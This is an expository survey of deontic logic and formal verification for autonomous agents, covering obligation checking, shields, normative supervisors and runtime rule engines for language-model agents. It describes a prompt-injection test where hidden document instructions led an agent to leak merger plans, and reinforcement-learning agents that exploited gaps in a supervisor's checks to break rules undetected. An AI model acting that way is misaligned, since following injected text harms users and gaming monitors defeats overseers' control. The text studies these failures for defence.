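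Each gradient took about 0.3 seconds to compute and the method needed about 300 of them, for a total of about 90 seconds. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a drone could adapt to new obligations while operating, provided they are rare, and they call for more thorough experiments. A drone in the air would need a safe behavior to follow during those 90 seconds, and a model of a real city would have many more states than their grid.

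They also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation. The drone ought to reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7, but if it goes north, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6. They forced the drone to move north and confirmed that the second duty held from there. This check works because an optimal policy assigns an action to every state, including those an agent following it would seldom enter.

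Chance makes it harder to tell whether the drone has violated anything. If the drone moves north, it may have chosen to, or it may have chosen to go east and slipped. The state and the duties from then on are the same in both cases. To decide whether the drone was at fault, an investigator needs a record of the actions it chose as well as the cells it visited.

### A better policy without the duty

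After the change, the drone does what its designers want but still doesn't have the duty they wrote down. The method changes the policy but not the rewards, so the optimal policy is still the short route past the playground. A program that checks the strategic ought would therefore return "no" for the playground duty both before and after the change.

In the car example, A ought to overtake if a crash is worth 0. Suppose the designer changes A's policy so that it always stays. A now satisfies Pr(G not-crash) ≥ 0.995, but overtaking is still the only optimal action, so by the definition A violates its duty to overtake every time it waits. The deontic check was useful at first because it showed that the rewards did not favour caution. To confirm that the repair worked, the designer has to check the new policy against the bound alone, which is ordinary probabilistic model checking without an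 "ought".

She could restore the duty by changing the rewards, for example by adding a penalty for entering the playground. Abbas and colleagues avoid this because a reward function often has to balance several requirements and is notoriously hard to adjust. Makarova and Abbas instead use their second, implicit reward function, so that satisfying the obligation means acting optimally under it.

Makarova and Abbas see a problem with this. They suspect that rewards on single steps cannot capture some PCTL requirements, as researchers have shown for other temporal requirements. The designer would then have to assign values to whole histories, and she would need a logical statement of what is best to decide which histories deserve a high value. The obligation would then explain the values that were supposed to explain it. Makarova and Abbas recognise that this seems to make the values unnecessary,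 which goes against the basic premise of the logic.

A simple case supports their suspicion for agents that may randomise, as the drone does. Suppose A overtakes with probability x, and overtaking carries a 1% risk of a crash. A satisfies Pr(G not-crash) ≥ 0.995 if x is at most 0.5. A's expected value is linear in x, whatever values the designer gives the histories, so the best x is 0, or 1, or every x is equally good. No choice of values therefore makes the optimal policies exactly those with x from 0 to 0.5. A second reward function can give A a duty to be at least this safe, but only by ranking some of the policies that satisfy the bound as worse than others.

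### Improving a policy under a constraint

Makarova and Abbas's 2025 paper directly follows up these experiments, but replaces the gradients with policy improvement, a standard method that goes through the states one by one and switches to a better action wherever it finds one. Their version starts with a policy that satisfies a bound such as Pr(φ U ψ) ≥ p. In each state, it picks the highest-value action among those that keep the probability of satisfying "φ until ψ" at or above p.

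This form suits a duty to arrive safely better than a duty never to crash. The designer can write the duty to arrive safely as "not-crash U arrived", which a car that waits forever does not satisfy.

The algorithm as published does not ensure that every policy it produces satisfies the bound, although Makarova and Abbas state that it does. It tests each state separately, while the bound applies at the start. Suppose A must reach its destination with probability at least 0.5, and half the time a closed road stops it for good at the first junction. If the road is open, A reaches a second junction, where a slow route always gets it to its destination and a fast route with a higher reward does so half the time. With the slow route, A's probability of arriving is 0.5 from the start. With the fast route, it is 0.5 from the second junction, so the algorithm accepts that route, and the probability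 from the start falls to 0.25. A programmer can prevent this by recalculating the probability from the start before accepting any change.

The algorithm can also stop at a policy that no single change would improve but that is far from the best. In one test on a grid, it stopped at a policy worth 26, while an exhaustive search found one worth 79. Random changes help the algorithm escape such policies. In a second test, which required reaching a goal without entering a hazard, it found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at the most favourable setting. Both test models are tiny, with six and four states respectively.

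*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, credits the method with showing why the agent prefers one action to another. It objects that the method has to store a model of every state and transition, which is unrealistic for most real environments, and that it assumes norms never conflict.

The thesis favors an approach by Neufeld that needs no such model. The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward among them. Car A therefore doesn't weigh the risk of a crash against reward. Staying carries a risk of one in 100,000 because of the van, and overtaking carries a risk of one in 100, so A stays however high the reward for overtaking. If norms conflict, the agent can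 still choose an action with the fewest expected violations.

A drawback of strict priority is that any reduction in expected violations, however small, outweighs any amount of reward. Neufeld also offers a version in which all actions below a set number of expected violations count as acceptable, though according to the thesis this number may be somewhat arbitrary. The number plays much the same role as p. Giving priority to avoiding violations also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting gaps in the rules. In one of the thesis's experiments, a simulated taxi learned to wait until evening before fetching its passenger, because the rules allowed it to drive fast then.

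Other researchers constrain learning agents without any deontic operator. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular* (2025) keeps safety limits separate from the objective, on the grounds that a single number hides the trade-off between safety and performance. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) maximises reward under PCTL constraints that hold both during and after training. The drone's requirement would fit this framework if the "ought" were removed.

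### Neural policies and finite models

These checks need a finite list of states, but a neural network usually takes continuous measurements as input. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues checked comes from cart-pole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It has 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, which makes it far larger than the grids. They wrote 20 strategic obligations for it and reported times for seven, which each took 21 to 25 seconds to check on an old laptop processor. The check is therefore fast enough for models of this size.

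How well the answers apply to a real cart depends on how the model was built. *DeepAveragers* (2020) describes how to build such models from a fixed set of recorded experience. A program turns the recorded states into a table and solves it by value iteration. An obligation that holds in the table is about the table's own optimal policy. It applies to a separately trained network only if the network makes the same choices, and to the cart only if the recordings represent the cart's motion well.

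The method also penalizes transitions that the data cover poorly, to keep the agent close to recorded behavior. This is sensible for control, but under the expected ought the penalties also affect the agent's duties. If nobody recorded the cart near the left end of its track, the checker may report that the agent ought to avoid that area. The designer can't tell from the formula alone whether this duty comes from the task or from missing data, but she can find out by removing the penalties and checking again.

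Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured how closely a finite model matched learned networks. They trained teams of five to seven simulated drones, then fitted a decision tree to each drone's network. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Using the model checker PRISM, they calculated a 0.3% probability of collision in the tree model, against a limit of 1%. Simulations of the original networks differed from the verified results by less than 0.6 percentage points.

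A tree that agrees with its network on 97.9% of steps would still differ from it about four times in a run of 200 steps, and one wrong move can cause a collision. The simulations are therefore essential to the result. Farooq and Iqbal also estimate a worst case for seven drones by adding up the possible error for each of the 21 pairs. They describe the total of 1.68 percentage points as leaving the collision probability well below the limit of 1%, but the total alone exceeds that limit. Only the simulated rate of 0.38% supports the safety claim for seven drones, which remains unproved.

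Checking the network directly avoids the tree but usually establishes a narrower property. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of a single decision from checks of behavior over time. A single-decision check can prove that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, even if its sensors are slightly wrong. Tools for this are mature. But small errors can accumulate, and a policy that passes at every step may still lead to a crash. Checks over many steps need a model of the environment, and the computation they require rises steeply with the number of steps. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls the assumption that a discrete model can faithfully represent the environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases".

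### Choosing p

Makarova and Abbas concede that a threshold can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive it from the failure rates of a system's components and from a wider argument about what is acceptable where the system will operate. Farooq and Iqbal take their 1% limit from US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on keeping aircraft apart. The drone's threshold of 0.75 has no such basis. It would allow the drone to enter the playground on one trip in four. The average-gradient policy achieved a probability close to 1 of staying out, although its utility was about 10 points lower.

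A low p can also produce a duty that no action violates. In the running example, both staying and overtaking avoid a crash with probability at least 0.99, so A has the duty with p = 0.99 whatever value is assigned to a crash. That value matters only when p is above 0.99. A designer can detect such a duty by using PRISM to compute the lowest probability of avoiding a crash across all policies. If p is no higher than that, the duty does not restrict the agent.

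A threshold that seems strict for one run may be too lax for a fleet. If each run has a 0.3% chance of a collision and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 runs is about 95%. The designer should therefore decide how many collisions are tolerable over the fleet's lifetime and calculate the threshold for each run from that number.

Probability also changes what counts as evidence of a violation. One crash shows that G not-crash is false, but not that A violated a duty to avoid crashes with probability at least 0.99, because a car that meets this duty may still crash on one trip in a hundred. One safe trip does not show that A complied, either. An investigator would need 299 independent trips in a row without a crash to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%, and about 300,000 to conclude that it is at most one in 100,000.

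## Enforcing obligations while an agent runs

All the checks so far need a model that a program can search before the agent starts work, and sometimes no such model exists. A search-and-rescue robot may join a new team with new rules at every disaster, so its builders don't know which norms it will have to follow. An agent built on a large language model acts by generating text, and no manageable list of states covers everything it might do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying a whole system of this kind in advance as impractical for now.

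Run-time checking is easier than advance verification because the mechanism follows only the events that actually happen, checking at each step whether the agent may take its next action. For the same reason, it provides no assurance about situations that never arise, and *SoK* treats it as a complement to advance verification rather than a replacement.

### Blocking some actions and triggering others

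The rescue robot is the example that van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, use for agents that meet their norms only after deployment. The robot already has its abilities and its own way of choosing actions. Its new team adds a norm: after surveying a room, tell the other searchers before going to another room. The norm is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), and a program converts it into rules about the present and the next step:

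- If the robot has surveyed the room, it has not just moved on, and it has either told the others or is waiting to.
- If the robot is waiting, then at the next step it does not move on, and it either tells the others or keeps waiting.

"Waiting" is an extra atom that carries the duty from one step to the next. The mechanism blocks any action the rules exclude, such as leaving too early. It can also trigger an action the robot's own decision procedure would never choose, such as sending the message. But it doesn't force the robot to send the message at any particular step, and a robot that stays in the room forever without telling anyone complies with the norm. The part of LTL that van Riemsdijk and colleagues execute leaves out rules requiring something to happen eventually.

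Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that every run their mechanism allows complies with the norms. The proof holds partly because the mechanism allows no action when every available one would violate a norm, so the agent stops acting. This can happen if a required action is impossible at the time, or if one norm requires what another forbids. The researchers leave the choice of which norm to violate for future work. Stopping this way may be acceptable for a robot in an empty room, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving if it receives no further commands.

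### Shields and the norms that LTL can express

A *shield* is a filter on an agent's actions that a program computes from a temporal formula. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) describes how the program uses a simplified Markov decision process (MDP) of the environment and any adversaries in it to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation. The shield then either offers the agent only the safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses.

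They ask which norms an engineer can write in LTL for a tool like this, and prove that no LTL formula can behave as an obligation in every respect. Suppose a formula N represented "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly the paths that comply. Its negation would represent "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No path can violate a permission, so not-N would be true of every path, including the compliant ones on which N is true, which is a contradiction. The proof depends on the negation working as a permission. An engineer who only wants to pick out the compliant paths doesn't need that, and can write G(q → p).

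Neufeld and colleagues provide an algorithm that translates a whole set of norms into a formula. For every combination of the basic statements that can label a state, the algorithm uses a theorem prover for defeasible rules to find the obligations in force there. The formula forbids each combination that leaves an obligation unfulfilled. Twenty basic statements have about a million combinations, but the algorithm needs to go through them only once, before training. Because the theorem prover has already applied the exceptions and priorities among the norms, the formula accounts for them. It also accounts for rules about what counts as what, such as that picking up wood counts as deforestation.

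A temporal formula can't always capture a norm about actions exactly, because the model labels only states. The formula has to describe an action by the states before and after it, and a different action may fit the same description. Contrary-to-duty norms are harder still to express. Suppose that car A ought not to crash, and ought to call for help if it does. A formula that requires full compliance reduces to G not-crash (A never crashes), so the rule about calling adds nothing. A formula that also allows a crash followed by a call reduces to the rule about calling, so it no longer prohibits crashing.

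Neufeld and colleagues tested this on a small game in which a merchant crosses a forest to a market, collecting wood and ore on the way. Bandits attack in some areas. They compared the LTL formulas with a *normative supervisor*, a program that applies the rules directly while the agent plays.

| Norms | Best path under the LTL formula | Path under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pick up wood if you already carry some. | brings one piece of wood to market | the same |
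| Don't cut down a tree then, either. | the same on this map, but on others the formula could also forbid walking from a tree to wood in the next cell | cuts and collects from one tree |
| Avoid danger, but if you are in danger, hand over your goods. (full compliance) | can't leave home, because every route starts through a dangerous area | enters the area it can't avoid, hands over its goods, then takes the safe route |
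| The same norms, accepting danger if the merchant hands over its goods | goes through both dangerous areas | as above |

The middle column is weaker evidence than the last column because Neufeld and colleagues picked the best path for each formula by hand. They did not run a shield because the shielding tool was still under development.

The failure in the danger case comes from using a single pass-or-fail formula. An engineer could instead write "avoid danger" and "hand over your goods" as separate formulas and rank them. For future work, Neufeld and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a policy with several objectives accepts the weaker standard only where full compliance is unlikely.

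### Choosing the least bad action

Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the supervisor in 2021, and *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) tests it at length. At each step, the supervisor translates what the agent observes into facts, combines them with the rules and runs the theorem prover. It removes the actions that would violate a rule, and the agent takes the most valuable action left. If none is left, the supervisor selects the actions that violate the fewest rules.

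One test used Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and can eat ghosts for extra points after swallowing a power pellet. Neufeld took an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts and forbade it to eat any. Over 1,000 games, the agent won 90.7% and ate an average of 0.043 ghosts per game. It broke the rule only when it was trapped, usually between two edible ghosts, and every move risked eating one. The reasoning took 1.1 milliseconds per step on average and 97 milliseconds at most. Choosing among violations took 46 milliseconds on average.

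Counting violations gives every rule the same weight, so a designer who wants one rule to count for more has to repeat it. When Neufeld added a second rule against eating the blue ghost, blue ghosts eaten per game fell from 0.023 to 0.002, while orange ghosts eaten rose from 0.020 to 0.034. For car A, the designer would need enough copies of the rule against crashing to outweigh all the other rules that A might break at once. Counting violations also handles contrary-to-duty rules. In one position where Pac-Man was trapped, every move was equally bad until Neufeld added a rule that Pac-Man should stand still if it eats a ghost. The supervisor then recommended only standing still.

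The supervisor has no information about the agent's plans, which the agent made without taking the rules into account. Neufeld also tried forbidding the power pellets, so that no ghost ever became edible. The violations stopped, but the agent won only 13.9% of its games, partly because it kept heading for the pellets. When the supervisor blocked that move, the agent sometimes stood still instead, and it could stay there until a ghost ate it.

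An agent trained with the supervisor on can learn to exploit gaps in the supervisor's checks. In a smaller maze, an agent that met the supervisor only after training ate no ghosts in 1,000 games. An agent that trained and played under it ate an average of 0.138 ghosts per game, yet the supervisor recorded no violations. This agent had learned to enter the power pellet's cell at the same moment as the ghost. The game makes the ghost edible and lets Pac-Man eat it in the same step, so the ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked the move. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) instead uses the supervisor during training to punish violations rather than block them. Neufeld concludes that it works best to punish violations during training and block them during operation.

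### Rule engines for language-model agents

Agents built on language models send emails, install software and make payments by calling external tools. The simplest way to give such an agent rules is to write them in its instructions, but the model may not follow them. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document (prompt injection). Language models are also unreliable at checking whether an agent follows its rules. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a recorded run satisfies a temporal constraint. Accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of constraints grew from 1 to 20.

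*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules in a separate engine. Its prototype, AgenticRei, sits between the agent and its tools and reduces each tool call or inter-agent message to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. The engine then permits or refuses the action without consulting the language model. It refuses anything that no rule permits, and also refuses if it times out or fails.

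The rules are written in Rei, a policy language with permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. Other rules determine which one takes precedence when two conflict. Rei builds on a standard language for describing classes of things, so a ban on reading health information also covers genetic test results once someone lists them as a kind of health information.

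Rei separates an agent's permissions from the obligations that come with them. For example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must notify the head of information security. In another example, a payments agent may make a large payment only with approval from the treasury. It must also file a report with the financial authorities within 15 days, unless a dispensation waives the report for that recipient. Joshi and colleagues point out that the rule engines companies commonly use can only allow or deny actions, so a designer has to add such obligations by hand.

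AgenticRei can withhold a forbidden payment, but it can't make the agent file the required report. Instead, it adds the duty to the result the agent receives, records a deadline, and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. The rescue robot's mechanism could trigger a required action itself. For simple duties, a designer could do the same here by having the software around the agent send the notification.

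In preliminary measurements on one computer, each decision took under 10 milliseconds, most of it communication overhead. The prototype checks approvals by matching the issuer's name, without verifying a cryptographic signature. Joshi and colleagues have not yet connected it to production agent software. They use worked examples to argue for the language, but have not tested how often agents comply or fulfil their duties.

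*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports such trials for a system called FORGE. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database language that derives new facts from given ones. FORGE keeps a graph of which messages and tool results may have influenced later ones. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and confidential data. In a test, a document contained hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an attacker. An agent given only a written warning sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent never sent them and still completed a harmless task every time.

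FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond on a customer-service benchmark, so speed is not its main drawback. On AgentDojo, a larger set of injection attacks, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. The graph records what *may* have influenced an email, so harmless emails can look suspect. Blocking can also help agents do their job. In the airline part of the customer-service benchmark, the agents' success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, presumably because FORGE's reasons for refusing an action helped them correct their mistakes.

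*Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's plan and then monitors its execution. It had no violations in five runs of the same airline benchmark, but its average score for completing tasks within the rules was only 50.8%. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces the written rules that come with an agent's add-on skills, such as never overwriting an existing file. Its check takes 0.27 seconds, but the whole process averages 4.38 seconds per run, mostly because a language model first has to translate the rules.

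Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE enforces its rules if it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. Those facts are often missing. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from three agent benchmarks through a temporal-logic monitor. The records rarely included approvals and never included times. A monitor can use them to detect that an agent took a risky type of action, but not to check whether it had approval for a payment or logged an access within 60 seconds. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the rules, since FORGE allows any unsafe action they permit.

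### When blocking comes too late

A rule engine can safely refuse to send an email whenever it is in doubt, because refusing leaves things as they were. Refusing is not always safe when driving, because the car keeps moving. Suppose agent A is driving towards a stopped truck at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. A monitor checks ten times a second and blocks any action that would cause a crash before the next check. A covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor first blocks it from driving on when the truck is 2 metres away. A then brakes and hits the truck at 19.5 metres per second. The monitor applied its rule correctly at every step, but when it first intervened, no action could have prevented the crash.

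The normative supervisor has the same weakness, because it removes only actions that would immediately violate a norm. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car on a one-way street that leads to a private road. By the time the supervisor detects a problem, the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally. Choosing the less serious violation limits the damage, but the supervisor can't undo the turn into the street.

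The designer can instead have the monitor block any action that would leave A closer than the safe distance. But the formula for that distance depends on assumptions about braking and response times, which are themselves a small model. Someone also has to prove in advance that from any safe state, A has an action that leads to another safe state. A shield uses its MDP to look ahead more generally.

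A third source of look-ahead is past behaviour. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, record an agent's runs, group its situations into a finite set of states and estimate how often each state leads to each other one. The result is a Markov chain. While the agent runs, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state, and ProbGuard intervenes if this falls below a threshold. In a driving simulator, it warned of two collisions this far ahead:

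| Threshold | First collision | Second collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 seconds | 12.57 seconds |
| 0.5 | 1.76 seconds | 23.02 seconds |
| 0.7 | 23.87 seconds | 38.66 seconds |

Car A needs four seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, so the two shortest warnings would come too late. The highest threshold gives it plenty of time, but a stricter monitor raises more false alarms. Wang and colleagues report no false alarms at a setting that matches the lowest threshold in the table. Their longest warning at that setting, across all the traffic rules they tested, was 15.84 seconds, but in the table the warning came a third of a second before the first collision. They learned each chain from only 30 runs, which they acknowledge is far too few to certify its probabilities.

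A warning also has to change what the agent does. In tests with household agents run by a language model, ProbGuard added its warning to the model's instructions. Unsafe behaviour fell by 65%, and the agents completed tasks at 80% of their usual rate. Halting the agents reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished.

The chain describes what an agent usually does from a given state but doesn't show what else it could do. If A's probability of staying safe falls to 0.2, A may still be able to brake in time, or it may already be too late. To distinguish these cases, the monitor needs a model that represents A's actions as choices, like the MDP behind a shield.

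## Choosing between deontic logic and other formal methods

An engineer who wants to ensure that car A never crashes can use several established methods besides deontic logic, and some of them check more directly whether the car is safe. These methods differ in what input they need, which possibilities they cover, and whether they can express duties.

### One requirement, several methods

Plain temporal model checking needs a finite model and the formula "on all paths, G not-crash". In the overtaking example, the check fails and the program prints a counterexample, but the engineer has to work out that A could have avoided the crash by staying behind the truck.

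Alternating-time temporal logic, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman described in 2002, can express that ability in a formula by replacing "on all paths" with a statement about what an agent or group can force. A can force G not-crash if it has a strategy, a plan covering all its later choices, that avoids a crash whatever the other drivers do. Staying behind the truck at every step is such a strategy, even where O_A G not-crash is false because A can choose again later. When two drivers meet head-on, neither can force G not-crash alone, but they can force it together.

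The standard version of this logic assumes that every agent can see the whole state. So when the lane at the blind bend is empty, A can "force" F passed, even though A cannot know that the lane is empty.

Both methods represent behaviour as separate states and steps, but speed and distance change continuously. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the car could reach within some period, then tests whether the set includes a crash. Suppose A is travelling at 19 to 21 metres per second and brakes at 4.5 to 5.5 metres per second squared for a stopped truck 50 metres ahead. A stops after 32.8 to 49.0 metres, so it can't hit the truck. If A's speed could be as high as 22 metres per second, it could need 53.8 metres to stop, and the test would fail. Programs often compute a set larger than the true one because the exact set is too hard to find, so a failed test may be a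 false alarm.

A barrier certificate avoids computing the set. The engineer looks for a function of the state that is zero or more at the start and negative in every crash, and that can't become negative while the system runs. For a car with gap g, speed v and braking rate b, one such function is

h = g − v² / 2b,

which is the space left over once the car has stopped. In a crash, g is 0 and v is positive, so h is negative. While A brakes, g shrinks at rate v, and v² / 2b shrinks at exactly the same rate, so h stays constant. If h is at least 0 when A starts to brake, A never crashes. If the engineer finds no suitable function, however, she has learned nothing about the car.

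A theorem prover for hybrid systems, which mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, can prove the same result for every speed and braking rate at once. The KeYmaera X proof about Mobileye's rules is an example. The engineer often has to supply the key condition, such as h ≥ 0.

Signal temporal logic needs no model. Its formulas describe measurements over time, and a program evaluates them on a recorded drive. For G(gap > 0), which requires the gap to stay above zero, the program can report both whether the drive passes and the smallest gap, such as 0.8 metres. The result covers only that drive, and a driver who overtook blindly on an empty road may still pass by a wide margin.

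Other tools check the code that makes a car's decisions. Some agent programs store beliefs and goals explicitly and use them to select plans. The model checker AJPF explores every run of such a program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run, and that checking it in advance doesn't slow the agent down. An engineer could prove that A never chooses to overtake while it believes that B is coming, but the proof would not establish that A's beliefs are true.

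Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues used this approach for ETHAN, an agent described in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects. ETHAN then ranks the plans by the principles they violate. Model checking confirmed that ETHAN selected a plan that violated a principle only if every other available plan was worse. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) presents this ranking as an advance on classifying choices as either ethical or unethical.

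The ETHAN check tests whether the agent follows its ranking, which the check for a dominance ought does not. But the ETHAN check depends on the planner's labels, so if the planner fails to label overtaking as dangerous, ETHAN may choose to overtake and still pass.

| Method | What it needs | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal model checking | a finite model | no path in the model contains a crash | who could have prevented a crash, if the check fails |
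| Alternating-time logic | a finite model with each agent's actions | A, or a group, can prevent a crash | whether they will, or ought to |
| Reachability analysis | equations of motion and ranges of values | no crash within the period | what happens later |
| Barrier certificate | equations of motion and a suitable function | no crash at any time | whether the equations fit the car |
| Hybrid theorem proving | a symbolic model and a key condition | no crash for any values that meet the assumptions | whether the assumptions hold on the road |
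| Signal temporal logic | a recorded drive | no crash on that drive, and by what margin | all other drives |
| Agent-program checking | a program in a supported language | the program's choices follow its policy | whether its beliefs and labels are correct |
| Dominance ought | a finite model with values | every optimal action rules out a crash | whether A acts optimally |

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will always obey a given set of rules. The theorem doesn't cover trivial rules or rules that an agent can't always follow. Any practical method therefore has to restrict the agents it accepts, examine only some of their behaviour, or sometimes fail to give an answer.

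### Whether G not-crash is already a norm

For a single requirement that the car must never violate, an engineer doesn't need an obligation operator, because ordinary verification already treats G not-crash as a norm. If the formula holds on all paths, she also knows more than a positive deontic check would tell her, since A is safe in the model whether or not it acts optimally.

It is harder to apply to rules that people break and then make amends for. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL might be unsuitable for such rules. His example is a fictional privacy law with three sections:

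1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

In Governatori's example, an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the collection of personal information but doesn't make it permitted. Because the law allows collecting medical information only when collecting personal information is permitted, collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed. But when he wrote the law in LTL, with G for prohibitions and F for permissions, the organisation's conduct satisfied every formula.

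Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in his translation, because "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". They use LTL to sort all possible runs into three classes:

- A run is compliant if, at every step, there is a court order or nobody collects either kind of information.
- It is weakly compliant if someone collects personal information illegally, destruction follows each time, and nobody collects medical information illegally.
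- It is violating if someone collects medical information without an order, or collects personal information without one and never destroys it.

Every run belongs to exactly one class, and the organisation's run is classed as violating, as the lawyers said. LTL can therefore describe a violation and the recovery from it. Governatori concedes that he has refuted only one formalisation. He adds that standard deontic logic produces the same paradox, so replacing G and F with O and P alone would not solve it.

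He also objects that this kind of solution requires people to work out first which norms apply and when. This objection has some force. Section 3 of the law refers to a *permission*, but Alechina and colleagues replace it with a *court order*, because only a court order gives the permission. If the legislature later allowed collection with the person's consent, a logic that represents permission properly would need one new rule, but an engineer using LTL would have to find every formula in which "court order" stands for "permitted". This would be much harder with several hundred sections than with three.

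### What violation atoms cover

An engineer can keep her ordinary model checker and add violation atoms, one for each agent and each rule. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines obligations and prohibitions from similar atoms. Under its definition, however, an agent can't have two obligations with different deadlines at the same time. For example, a tenant doesn't owe June's rent until May's deadline has passed or the tenant has paid for May.

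Atoms cover at least part of each task for which an engineer might want an obligation operator:

| Task | What violation atoms can do | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Violation and recovery | require a call for help after a violation | which remaining option is least bad, unless she ranks them |
| Permission | test whether some path gets A past the truck without a violation | the difference between a forbidden action and an impossible one |
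| Several duty-bearers | record separately whether A or B broke a rule | whether A ensured its own safety or was lucky |
| Consequences of a rule set | test whether a crash can happen without a violation, and whether every path contains one | duties that follow from the value of outcomes |

A ranking fills the gap in the first row without an obligation operator. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, give each ethical property a test for violations and a priority. Their program compares two actions at the highest priority where the number of violations differs, and ranks the action with fewer violations higher. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), and lying breaks the rule of truthfulness (priority 50). The program ranks lying higher but still records it as a violation. If two actions tie at every priority, the program reports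 that it can't rank them.

The other gaps are harder to fill. To distinguish an agent that ensures a safe outcome from one that is just lucky, an engineer needs an operator for what the agent's action guarantees, such as "sees to it that". Atomic propositions also don't determine which duties a reward function creates, because someone has to decide where they hold. The case for a deontic logic is therefore strongest when the engineer needs to assign responsibility, interpret a set of values, or work with rules that refer to each other's permissions.

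### Testing rules before building the agent

Rules can be faulty even if every agent obeys them, and a designer can look for some of these faults before she has a model of the agents. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents a framework for this called LogiKEy. It translates deontic logics into classical higher-order logic, which has powerful theorem provers.

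The translation treats a formula as a function from possible worlds to true or false. O p becomes the function that returns true at a world w if p is true at every ideal alternative of w. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL can then search for a proof that a duty follows from the rules. Its model finder, Nitpick, searches for a situation in which the rules hold and the duty doesn't.

A LogiKEy project has three layers: a logic, a theory containing the rules, and the cases to which they apply. If standard deontic logic produces a contradiction about calling for help after a crash, the designer can switch to a logic with conditional obligation, restate the rules and try the same cases again. One drawback is that LogiKEy uses higher-order logic, which is undecidable, so no program can answer every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that decidable problems in simpler logics can remain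 decidable after translation, and the provers pass them to specialised solvers. They also report case studies, including one on European data-protection law, in which undecidability did not prevent useful experiments.

Lawyers and ethicists who help write the rules may prefer something closer to English. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) defines a language for "SLEEC rules". For car A, a rule could be "when Crash then CallForHelp within 1 minutes otherwise AlertOwner". The "otherwise" part applies if A misses the deadline, so the language can express, without using O, what A must do after a failure. An "unless" part adds exceptions.

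The language cannot directly express a duty never to crash, because every prohibition needs a time limit to keep it from disabling an event permanently. At most, the designer can forbid a crash for a set period after some other event.

A program translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for interacting systems, in which a special event called "tock" marks each unit of time. The model checker FDR then looks for pairs of rules that conflict and for rules that are redundant. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to a care robot with these two rules, among others:

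- After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes.
- If a person is on the floor, it must call within four minutes. But if the person doesn't assent, it must not call for four minutes.

Suppose someone falls and doesn't agree to a call, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The first rule requires a call by the third minute, but the second forbids one until the fourth. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict.

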